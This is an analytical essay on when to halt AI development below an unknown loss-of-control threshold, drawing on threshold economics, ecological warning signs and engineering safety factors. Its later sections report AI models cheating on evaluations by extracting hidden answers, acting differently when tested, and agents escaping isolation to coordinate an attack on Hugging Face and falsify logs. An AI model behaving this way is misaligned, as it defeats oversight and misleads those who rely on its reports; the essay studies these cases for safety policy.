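Delays are longest when progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Very slow progress favors launching at once because waiting reduces the risk so little, while very fast progress requires only a short wait. In this model, if some waiting is worthwhile, the risk at launch does not depend on the starting risk. With a yearly reduction of 10 percent, people who start at a risk of 80 percent instead of 50 wait about 14 years and still launch at 19 percent.

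Several refinements change the delays but not the overall pattern. A 3 percent discount rate lengthens the 9.4-year delay to about 11.3 years. Diminishing value of extra years also favors waiting, while a better quality of life after launch usually favors launching sooner. Bostrom separates the time before a sufficiently capable system exists from any pause between building it and fully deploying it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have the real system to study, so he would often build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years. If tests can reveal how risky the system is, he prefers a policy that responds to the results over a fixed launch date.

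The old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, so giving priority to the worst off would tend to shorten the delay. Bostrom doesn't treat any of this as a policy recommendation. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as work moving to less careful countries or a temporary ban becoming permanent. His advice to move quickly at first also assumes that developers can build a dangerous system and keep control of it until they deploy it. If a system can cross the danger threshold during training, the pause comes too late.

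### Counting future generations

Those who count future generations reject Bostrom's starting point, because extinction would not only kill everyone now alive but also prevent every life that could have followed. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay would take away at most one part in 100,000 of its future, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom acknowledges this argument and notes that his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can be best on this view if they lower existential risk. He leaves a fuller analysis for later work.

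A small change to his waiting model shows how much the best delay depends on whose interests count. Ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, because new generations replace those who die. The harm from waiting is instead the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and safety work cuts a starting risk of 50 percent by 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 1 percent.

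Future people might also benefit from AI, so counting them does not necessarily raise L. If their gains and losses grew in the same proportion, B and L would both be multiplied by the same number and the stopping level would not change. L rises if future people could get most of the gains later, after a safer delay. For example, if nine-tenths of the benefit of each unit would arrive eventually anyway, taking the unit now is worth only a tenth as much. An L of 4 then becomes at least 40 when measured against that smaller benefit, and the state should not start yet.

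Some opponents of superintelligence disagree with Bostrom mainly about the odds. He says Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, regard disaster as almost certain. Under his own first model, he would also reject an immediate launch if the risk were above 97 percent. Others hold that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation justifies an indefinite moratorium, and their disagreement with him is about the stakes.

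### When slowing down raises the total risk

Concern for the distant future can also be a reason to hurry. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe. As in Gan's special case, all the danger comes from time spent at a level, so faster progress reduces exposure at each one. Speeding up therefore raises the chance of long-term survival if the yearly risk eventually falls toward zero, but catastrophe is certain at any speed if it never does.

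They also give a reason to expect the yearly risk to fall. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The risk may therefore rise at first and later decline, even if new technology is always more dangerous in itself. This argument assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger.

Their argument adds a risk from waiting to the running example. Suppose that a state with L = 4 has safely reached level 3, where it has 7 units at stake. If staying there carries no risk, it should stop. But if staying carries a 20 percent chance of losing everything, its expected stake falls to 5.6. Suppose also that AI at level 6 would remove this danger. The state has a four-in-seven chance of reaching level 6 safely, where it would have 10 units, so its expected stake from going on is 5.7. This is slightly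 higher, so it should go on despite a 43 percent chance of crossing the threshold.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the advance itself. In the "Russian roulette" model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss, each new technology is an experiment with its own chance of catastrophe. As with a fixed danger threshold, going faster doesn't change the total risk, and only giving up later experiments lowers it. Their argument alone therefore gives no reason to hurry toward such a threshold.

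Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. In their counterexample, dangerous technology can accelerate, but protective policies and tools improve on their own timetable. In one version, where technology grows as the square root of time, humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology grows faster than linearly while the protections keep to the same timetable, that chance drops to zero. A government that speeds up AI capability but leaves safety research and regulation at their old pace is closer to this counterexample than to the balanced acceleration they defend.

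## What a safe step reveals about the threshold

A state that moves from level 2 to level 3 without losing control learns that the threshold is not between 2 and 3, but nothing about where above 3 it lies. Before the step, there was a one-in-eight chance that the threshold was between 3 and 4, and the same chance that it was between 8 and 9. Afterwards both chances are one in seven, so the state has no more reason than before to expect a nearby threshold rather than a distant one.

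Diekert calls this affirmative learning. After a step, people learn either that the new level is safe or, too late, that it is not. He compares it to blowing up a balloon when you know roughly how large balloons get before they burst, but not when this one will. In an earlier version of the paper, he describes people walking toward a cliff in complete darkness.

Diekert's main example is a freshwater reservoir that salt water may spoil, like the one Tsur and Zemel studied. Its users know only that the amount they have taken so far is safe. They must decide whether to take more, how much more, and whether to do so in one step or several. He also studies rival users of the reservoir, but the simplest case has a single owner.

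That owner should explore once or never. If staying at the present amount is best this year, it will also be best next year, because the owner learns nothing by staying and faces the same decision again. If taking more is best, the owner should go straight to the final amount, because splitting the increase into smaller steps delays the benefits without lowering the total risk. In the AI example, a single step from 0 to 3 has a 70 percent chance of being safe. Three steps of one unit have chances of 9/10, 8/9 and 7/8, which also multiply to 70 percent.

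Diekert also finds that exploration is worth less when the current safe level is more valuable, because there is less to gain and more to lose. With L = 4, a state at level 0 should advance by 3, a state at level 2 by 1, and a state at level 3 not at all. The same reasoning applies if existing AI becomes more useful without any advance in capability. Suppose companies in a state at level 2 get 2 more units of benefit from their existing systems, while the next unit of capability still adds 1. The state now has 8 units at stake instead of 6. Its expected loss from advancing rises from 0.75 to 1 per unit, so it should stay where it is.

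### When small steps help

Developing AI in small steps lowers the risk of each step but not the total risk. Small steps can still help if a large overshoot does more damage than a small one. Diekert finds this feature in Rob's 1991 model of an industry that does not know how large its market is. Building far too much capacity costs more than building too little several times, so the industry should expand gradually. In a 2004 model by Costello and Karp, a regulator sets a pollution quota without knowing what it costs firms to cut pollution. Once the quota is loose enough to have no effect, loosening it further does no extra harm, so the regulator should experiment only once.

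Suppose that in the AI example each unit of overshoot past the threshold adds 2 units of loss on top of L = 4. The table compares ways of climbing from 0 to 3, leaving out the loss from delay. Expected overshoot is the average over all outcomes, counting a safe climb as zero.

| Number of equal steps | Chance of crossing | Expected overshoot | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.45 | 0 |
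| 3 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 30% | 0.015 | 0.87 |

Smaller steps help only if the state notices that it has crossed the threshold and stops at once. The benefit must also outweigh the delay. Diekert shows that a gradual approach is worthwhile only if the damage rises steeply enough with the size of the overshoot. In his example, a patient owner covers a smaller share of the distance in the first step than an impatient one.

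But small steps need not be slow. In one case that Décamps and colleagues analyze, the manager of a resource would like to cut reserves to a lower level all at once, but only if this did not cross the tipping point. Because the manager cannot know beforehand whether it would, the best approach is to extract continuously at very high speed. Going a little faster always brings a slight improvement, so there is no single best speed.

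Whether overshoot matters for AI depends on what loss of control looks like. A system just past the threshold might have few resources and make mistakes, so people might still contain the damage, as in the "bounded" loss of control that Stix and colleagues describe. They would have less chance of containing a much stronger system. But if crossing the threshold leads to extinction, a larger overshoot cannot make the outcome worse. And if a system past the threshold can rapidly improve itself, it may soon be far beyond it even if the last human step was small. The overshoot argument is therefore stronger for accidents that people can recover from than for the permanent loss of control that the threshold marks.

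A physical or economic limit on the size of each step also leads to gradual exploration. Diekert gives this as one reason why learning takes several periods in Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, where the economy cannot replace its capital quickly. Such a limit also makes the plan slightly more cautious. If future benefits lose a fifth of their value each year, his formulas imply that an owner who can move freely goes from 0 to about 4.2, while one who can move at most one unit a year stops at about 3.9. The difference arises because an owner who moves all at once gets the full amount for one period even if the threshold lies near the start.

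AI developers face limits of this kind because training a stronger model takes chips, electricity and time. These limits explain why progress comes in steps, but not why developers should make the steps smaller than they have to be. A better reason for smaller steps is that developers can choose the size of a training run but not exactly how capable the model will be. If a state aims for level 3 from level 0 and may land anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5, its expected payoff falls from 0.9 to about 0.83. If it aims for level 3 from level 2 and may land anywhere between 2.5 and 3.5, the expected payoff of the whole climb is about 0.89. The advantage of the smaller step is modest because the payoff is fairly flat near its peak.

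Small steps help most when a state can see a warning between them. If a reliable warning appeared one unit below the threshold, a state moving half a unit at a time would always see it before crossing, while a state moving three units at a time could pass both the warning and the threshold in one step. Weaker AI systems may fail in ways that show developers what stronger ones will do, which supports a gradual approach. But a system that can recognize a test may behave well until it is strong enough not to need to, and then a series of clean tests would reveal little about where the threshold is. Time between steps can also help if safety researchers use it to make the next level less dangerous, but that benefit comes from waiting and depends little on the size of the steps.

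### The highest level so far

The state's capability level may also move on its own, like the randomly fluctuating reserves that Décamps and colleagues study. They show that the manager needs to track both the current reserves and the lowest level they have ever reached. The manager learns more about the tipping point only when reserves fall below that record low. The record low also determines how far reserves should recover before extraction resumes.

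For AI, the record to track is the highest capability level reached so far. What a deployed model can do in practice may vary from month to month, depending on the tools people give it and how many copies they run. Suppose its capability ranges from 2.5 to 3.2 over a year without disaster. The state then knows that the threshold is above 3.2 and would learn nothing more from a second year in the same range, but a single week at 3.6 would be a new test. A state that averages level 3 but once reaches 3.6 has run a 36 percent risk of crossing the threshold, not 30 percent, so a stopping rule should apply to the peak rather than the average.

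The record of safe steps is a reliable guide only if the threshold stays where it is. Even then, a short time at a high level may prove less than it seems to. Li and colleagues describe a model by Crépin and Nævdal in which a high level slowly builds up stress in a system, causing disaster once the stress passes an unknown limit. Suppose stress starts at zero and rises toward the current level at a continuous yearly rate of one fifth of the remaining gap. Five years at level 3 would then test the system no further than a permanent stay at level 1.9. Stress would keep rising if the system stayed at level 3, so disaster could still follow without any further increase in level. AI might behave like this if the danger came from society's growing dependence on systems of a given capability.

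### Crossings that go unnoticed

A state that crosses the threshold may not find out for years. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study a planner who can see a disaster but not the crossing that triggers it. They give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which may already be collapsing irreversibly. Most models with an unknown threshold assume that the planner learns at once whether a step was safe, but Liski and Salanié think this assumption fits the facts poorly in most settings.

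They call the probability that an earlier step has already set off the disaster, given that it has not yet happened, the "legacy of the past". Suppose that a state moves quickly to level 3, which gives it a 30 percent chance of having crossed. Suppose also that a crossing leads to disaster after a random delay averaging five years, with the same chance of disaster in every year of waiting. If the state did not cross, a quiet period is certain. If it did, the chance of t quiet years is e^(−t/5). By Bayes' rule, which gives the updated probability in light of new evidence, the chance that the state has crossed after t quiet years is

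0.3 · e^(−t/5) / (0.7 + 0.3 · e^(−t/5))

After five years, e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 0.11/0.81, or about 14 percent. The result depends heavily on the average delay, and all the figures used here for that delay are assumptions.

| Quiet years at level 3 | Average delay of 1 year | Average delay of 5 years | Average delay of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 26% | 29% |
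| 2 | 5% | 22% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 21% |

A year without incident is fairly reassuring if disasters follow quickly, but hardly reassuring if they take decades. If the state thinks the three delays are equally likely, ten quiet years still leave a chance of about 10 percent that it has crossed. Over four-fifths of that chance comes from the 20-year case, because quiet years rule out fast disasters first. The result also depends on the assumption of a constant yearly chance of disaster after the crossing. If every disaster came exactly five years after the crossing, four quiet years would leave the chance at 30 percent, and the fifth would show whether the state had crossed. An AI system that waited for a good opportunity to escape control might be closer to this second pattern.

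Two states at the same level can also have very different chances of having crossed the threshold, depending on when they advanced. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, assume that an unseen crossing raises the rate of disaster from zero to a constant, which leads to the same arithmetic. They compare a decision maker who advanced early and then held nearly still with one who advanced only recently. With an average delay of five years, a state that reached level 3 ten years ago has a 5 percent chance of having crossed, compared with 23 percent for a state that reached level 1 ten years ago and has just jumped to level 3.

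This makes it risky to leave the decision to whoever is in office later. In *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) find that caps on early actions can improve welfare by limiting the discretion of officials who see the current level but hold biased beliefs about the danger.

Waiting gives no evidence that the next step is safe. When the state first reaches level 3, the threshold has a 10 percent chance of lying between 3 and 4. Quiet years make it more likely that the threshold is still ahead, so that chance rises toward about 14 percent. Guillouet and Martimort find that surviving can therefore justify more caution, since the decision maker has more left to protect. But near the top of the range of possible thresholds, the decision maker is almost sure of having crossed already and acts almost as if the future did not matter.

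A delay also reduces the expected loss from a crossing, because the state discounts a disaster that comes later. In Liski and Salanié's formula, an average delay of five years and a discount rate of 5 percent multiply that loss by 0.8. In the AI example with L = 4, a state that was sure it had not yet crossed the threshold should then continue to about 3.8 instead of 3. If a government refused to discount human extinction, the delay would not reduce the expected loss.

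If a state may already have crossed the threshold, its best response depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice who may have caused the first crack. If retreating would reduce the harm, the planner should retreat, wait while the legacy of the past shrinks, and later advance again, perhaps beyond the earlier level. In their pandemic example, this means an early lockdown followed by a period of rising infections. If retreating does little good, a larger legacy leads the planner to explore further, to enjoy the benefits while they last.

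Diekert argues that the once-or-never rule still holds when there is a delay between crossing the threshold and the disaster. In his model, the owner discovers the crossing only when disaster strikes, so taking several steps gives no extra chance to react. In Liski and Salanié's model, the planner can stop and resume because retreating reduces the damage even when the planner does not know whether they have crossed the threshold.

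The fatalistic argument could be dangerous if officials believe that control of AI is already lost. The argument holds only if nothing people do before the disaster could limit the harm. But they might still be able to remove AI systems from power grids and weapons, or keep enough working equipment and skilled staff to manage without them. If such measures would save many lives, officials who suspect the threshold has been crossed have a reason to pull back, even though the state cannot undo the crossing.

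## Warning signs before a threshold

Safe steps rule out the possible threshold locations a state has already passed, but they don't change the relative odds of the remaining ones. A warning sign would change those odds. It is a measurement that changes as a state approaches the threshold, before anyone crosses it. A state with such a sign could base its stopping rule on evidence instead of a fixed level.

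The best-developed theory of such signs comes from research on lakes, fisheries and the climate. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) explains it in a chapter that draws on a 2009 paper by Scheffer and colleagues. A lake's condition is like the position of a ball at the bottom of a valley, where the valley is the range of conditions from which the lake recovers. As more nutrients wash into the lake from farms, the valley becomes shallower. The ball still rests at the bottom, so the lake looks much the same, but the ball rolls back more slowly after each small push. Researchers call this slower recovery "critical slowing down". At the tipping point the valley disappears and the ball rolls into a different one, where the water is murky and full of algae.

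In a simple model that Dakos gives, a quantity x changes at the rate

γ · (x − a) · (x − b)

where γ is a positive constant, a is the level at which the system rests, and b is a higher level beyond which it runs away. After a small push away from a, the disturbance shrinks at the rate γ · (b − a). The recovery rate is therefore proportional to the distance between the resting level and the danger point. If that distance halves, recovery takes twice as long, and when a meets b the system no longer recovers at all. In more realistic models the relation is not exactly proportional, but recovery still slows steadily. The push can be tiny, so a researcher can measure the distance without any risk of crossing.

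Few people can deliberately disturb a whole lake or climate, but weather does so constantly. When a system recovers slowly from these shocks, its condition each week is more like the previous week's (higher autocorrelation), and the effects of successive shocks accumulate (higher variance). The table shows both for a system that receives one random shock a week.

| Recovery rate per week | Correlation between one week and the next | Variance, as a multiple of a single shock's |
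|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 25.5 |

Dakos found that autocorrelation rose before eight abrupt climate shifts in the Earth's past. According to the University of Virginia, a team led by Michael Pace used such warning signs to prevent a shift in a lake. The team slowly added nutrients to the lake while monitoring a second lake that received none and a third that received them throughout. They stopped adding nutrients to the first lake when its measurements passed limits set in advance. Its algae quickly declined, while the third lake had a large bloom. Pace said the system had detected warnings more than two weeks before the bloom.

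This evidence-based stopping rule worked. But the team had other lakes for comparison, knew what kind of disaster to expect, and could tolerate one lake tipping.

### Why the signs fail

Slowing down appears only when gradual pressure wears away a system's stability. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes three other ways a system can tip, none of which produces this signal.

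A system can tip by chance, when random shocks push the ball over the ridge even though the valley is no shallower. The average wait for such a jump is proportional to e^(D/N), where D is the depth of the valley and N is the strength of the random noise. If noise grows by a third, so that D/N falls from 8 to 6, the average wait shrinks to about a seventh. The larger shocks also raise the variance, so an observer may wrongly conclude that the system is losing stability.

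A system can also tip because conditions change too fast for it to adapt, even if it could withstand the same change made slowly. For example, society might adapt to a given level of AI over ten years but not over one. A single large shock, such as a huge forest fire, can also tip a system without warning.

The direction of the signal can also vary. In some systems the valley becomes narrower and steeper as the tipping point approaches, so variance and autocorrelation fall. Someone watching only for a rise would mistake the fall for a sign that the system was becoming safer.

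*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) uses simulated animal populations to demonstrate a further weakness in historical evidence for warning signs. Nothing was pushing these populations toward a tipping point, but 266 of them collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often just before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A chance collapse requires a quick run of bad luck, which looks much like slowing down. A researcher who searches for signals before past collapses will therefore find some even where no tipping point was approaching.

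The title of Boettiger and Hastings's *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012) refers to a California trial in which a mathematician testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. But several innocent people in a large city might match it. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments, which include the cases that did not collapse. In their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they add that any unusually large swing can mislead in the same way, whether or not a collapse follows.

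Results from real lakes are discouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long plankton records from nine lakes and found few shifts of the kind the theory covers. Most indicators did no better than chance, even though the researchers had chosen the data processing that gave the indicators their best results in lakes that did shift. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, also report classes of systems that always show warning signals and never tip.

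### The value of an imperfect sign

An unreliable warning sign can still be useful. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings treat choosing a sign as a trade-off between missed events and false alarms.

Suppose the state with L = 4 advances one unit at a time and runs a test before each step. The test raises an alarm 80 percent of the time if the threshold lies within the next unit, and 20 percent of the time if it is further away. At level 3, the chance that the next unit contains the threshold is one in seven, or 14 percent. That chance rises to 40 percent after an alarm and falls to 4 percent after a clear result. After a clear result, the expected loss from the next step is only 0.28, so the state can go beyond the level where it would otherwise have stopped.

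With this test, a good rule is to stop at the first alarm, or at level 7 if there is none. The table shows how that rule performs when the test is better or worse than the state assumes. Errors are independent across tests, and a state that stops does not test again.

| Missed thresholds | False alarms | Risk of crossing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, stop at level 3 | – | 30% | 0.9 |
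| 20% | 20% | 8% | 1.7 |
| 20% | 50% | 4% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 20% | 32% | 0.2 |

False alarms make the state stop too early, so it loses benefits but stays fairly safe. Missed thresholds are more dangerous, because the state climbs toward level 7 believing that the test would have stopped it. A state that relies on such a test does worse than one with no test. For AI, nobody knows either error rate, because there are no past crossings to check a sign against.

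### Capability tests

AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities and attach consequences to the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats its three new models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none of them reaches that level in AI self-improvement. If these capability levels lay at known distances below the danger threshold, reaching one would show how close a model was to it.

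A capability test measures how far AI has advanced, but not where the threshold is. A lake's recovery rate depends on the distance between the lake's current condition and its threshold, so it contains information about both. If a test places a state at level 3, the chance of crossing the threshold in the next unit is still one in seven. The test is still useful because a state needs to know when it reaches level 3 to obey a rule to stop there.

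Tests of narrower abilities can reveal more. To escape control, a system would probably need to be able to avoid monitoring, get hold of computing power, and carry out a long plan. If it fails at all of these, it is probably still below the threshold. As it nears the threshold, it should pass the tests one by one. The tests might give no warning if several abilities arrive together, or if the system performs below its ability. Capability tests are most convincing when a model is clearly too weak to be dangerous. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks limited capability does more than alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control over current models, but expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

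### Measured autonomy

METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time. Length means how long a person would need for the task, not how long the agent runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A system that usually fails at tasks that take a person a day is unlikely to manage a takeover that requires months of work, so its time horizon should lengthen well before it can escape control.

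METR used the measure this way for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

In May 2026, METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

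| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a bathroom scale that shows thousands of extra pounds when you put on boots. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring ordinary work. But the ability to get around a test's rules is also relevant to whether people can control a system, so the low figure this method produces may leave out part of the danger.

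METR still concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but an estimate based on the trend gives no warning of a sudden departure from it.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment and show considerable situational awareness. METR found Sol's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. An apparent improvement could then be a bad sign, like the fall in variance that precedes a shift in some lakes.

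### The Hugging Face incident

Unauthorized actions by AI systems provide evidence from outside planned tests. These incidents reflect what a system can do, what it tends to do, and how well people contain it. They should become more frequent and more serious as loss of control approaches. The closest equivalent of a lake's recovery rate would be the time people need to notice and undo an unauthorized action. A count of incidents is a poor measure because it also depends on how many agents are running and how closely people watch them. If one run in 100,000 causes a serious incident, a company that increases its runs from 100,000 to 10 million should expect 100 serious incidents instead of one, even if the agents have not changed.

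The most revealing case so far began on July 8, 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

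Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to cheat, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked their own scores to get information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all minor. The incident showed that a narrow goal can lead agents to attack an outside company, and that the records people use for monitoring may not be fully reliable.

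It did not show how much further the agents would have gone. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of AI misbehavior to cover this question, whether the behavior appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's fixes would address its causes. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

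One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. METR's concern about concealment suggests why, since more capable agents might leave fewer traces. The attack could also be seen as a contained failure. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control, and they left a huge record that investigators could read. With working tasks and proper isolation, they might never have worked together. On this view, the attack was closer to a chance jump than to a gradual loss of stability.

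However, the way the incident ended is weak evidence that people contained it. Activity declined after many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, and the investigators do not know why so many stopped then. Their report therefore cannot show how quickly people would have regained control if the runs had continued.

The incident should change a state's estimate more if such an event is much more likely near the threshold than far from it. For a state at level 3, the chance that the next unit contains the threshold rises from 14 to 40 percent if the event is four times as likely near the threshold, but only to 20 percent if it is one and a half times as likely. No one has the data to choose between these figures. The incident is better evidence that OpenAI's containment was poor in July 2026 than that the threshold was close. Stix and colleagues warn that, without a clear definition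 of loss of control, people may raise false alarms over lesser events and also miss early signs of actual loss of control.

### Lead time, misses and gaming

A usable warning sign has to appear early enough for people to act on it. Suppose a sign appears one unit below the threshold and AI advances by half a unit a month. The state has two months to stop development. If it spends six weeks investigating and another month deciding, AI will cross the threshold first. METR says a full investigation of an AI incident could take weeks or months, so a stopping rule should require a pause as soon as the warning sign appears, before the investigation begins.

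The sign must also rarely fail to appear before the threshold, and the state needs a way to check this before relying on it. Developers could train a model to misbehave in secret and see whether testers who haven't been told can detect the problem. Repeating such trials would avoid the selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings found, but the results might not hold for systems more capable than those tested.

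Resistance to gaming matters much more for AI than for lakes, because a lake does not react to being measured. An AI system may learn to pass a test without becoming safer, and a company whose next model depends on the result has a reason to train for the test. Either could raise the share of thresholds a test misses from 20 percent to 80 percent without the state noticing. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models on the basis of their written reasoning, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. Nuclear engineers can measure the multiplication of neutrons, a sign that is not subject to gaming, and some researchers hope to find an equivalent in measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

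Until a state has a warning sign it trusts, it can stop early if there is an alarm but not go further than planned because results are clear. In the example, it would stop at the first alarm, or at level 3 if there was no alarm before then. If the test is as good as the state believes, this rule has an expected payoff of 1.4, compared with 1.7 for continuing to level 7. If the test misses 80 percent of thresholds without the state knowing, the rule has an expected payoff of 0.6 and a 20 percent risk of crossing the threshold, compared with 0.2 and 32 percent for continuing to level 7.

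## What a safety margin has to cover

A state that can't trust any warning sign has to rely on its distance from the danger. Engineers do something similar when they build a bridge stronger than its traffic requires. A structure's safety factor is its strength divided by the largest load it should ever have to carry, so a bridge with a factor of 2 can hold twice that load. According to *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), numerical safety factors probably date from the second half of the nineteenth century. A safety margin is a difference, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft, rather than a ratio. The safety buffer in the AI example is a safety margin.

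The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets a general safety factor of 1.5 for large aircraft in the United States. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) gives minimum factors that depend on the material and on how engineers check the part.

| Part of a spacecraft | Minimum factor |
|---|---|
| Metal structure, tested | 1.4 |
| Crew cabin under internal pressure | 2.0 |
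| Unpressurized glass on a robotic mission, tested | 3.0 |
| Load-bearing fabric whose failure could cost lives or the vehicle | 4.0 |
| Unpressurized glass on a robotic mission, checked by calculation only | 5.0 |

Glass needs a high factor because it is brittle and always contains flaws. Without a test, its factor goes up from 3 to 5.

### Fixed factors and calculated probabilities

Hansson lists five things that a safety factor protects against: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, a wrong theory of how the structure fails, ways of failing that nobody has thought of, and mistakes in the design. Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with statistics. The other three are errors in the engineers' own knowledge and work, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for its own chance of being wrong.

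Probabilistic design replaces the fixed safety factor with a calculated chance of failure. Suppose a beam has an average strength of 200 and an average load of 100, both following a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. If each has a standard deviation of 20, the load exceeds the strength about once in 5,000 cases. If the standard deviation is 50 for the strength and 40 for the load, the load exceeds the strength in about 6 percent of cases, even though the ratio of the averages is still 2. As van der Merwe (2011) points out, a factor of 2 does not make a design twice as likely to be stable. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace the conventional safety factor altogether.

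The AI example supports this criticism. Stopping at level 3 when the best estimate of the danger threshold is level 5 gives a safety factor of about 1.7. That is higher than the factor for aircraft, but it still leaves a 30 percent risk of losing control.

However, a calculated probability is only as accurate as the distributions it assumes. Hansson notes that engineers often have too little data to tell two similar distributions apart, and that the two can differ greatly at the extremes. For a material with an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the gamma and lognormal distributions both give roughly a 15 percent chance that a sample is weaker than 80. The chance that it is weaker than 40 is about 1 in 21,000 under the gamma distribution and 1 in 340,000 under the lognormal, and a few hundred test samples could not show which is right.

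Hansson also imagines a ship whose calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. If the calculated chance of sinking is one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the true figure is one in a hundred, the overall chance is about one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error in the calculation.

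A supporter of probabilistic design could include that doubt in the calculation. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, says that the approach should in principle handle all the uncertainties, but that in practice engineers still use other safety concepts alongside it. However, the 1 percent is a guess. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two methods complement each other. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors deal with dangers that have no meaningful probability.

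A fixed factor can also give false confidence. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, invent a case in which 4 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight does not harm rats. Toxicologists commonly divide animal doses by 10 to get a safe dose for people, which here is 0.4 milligrams per kilogram. But given the uncertainty in the rat study and in human sensitivity, the highest harmless dose for people could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 33, so the rule may permit more than twice that dose.

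For AI, a state can therefore reasonably use probabilities to choose a stopping level and then stop somewhat below it, in case the probabilities are wrong. A state that is sure the threshold lies between 4 and 6 will calculate that stopping at 4 carries no risk. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the range is really 0 to 10, stopping at 4 carries a 4 percent risk.

### Four parts of an AI buffer

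The buffer of 2 in the example covers only uncertainty about where the threshold lies. That is enough only if the state knows its own capability level exactly and can stop the moment it decides to. In practice, a state has to act on its latest test results, so the gap between those results and its estimate of the threshold must cover four things.

| Part of the buffer | Can a state estimate it today? |
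|---|---|
| Error in measuring capability | Partly, and least well for the strongest models |
| Error in the estimated threshold | No, except by judgment |
| Progress between tests | Roughly, from past trends |
| Progress while the state decides on a halt and enforces it | The pace roughly, the delay hardly at all |

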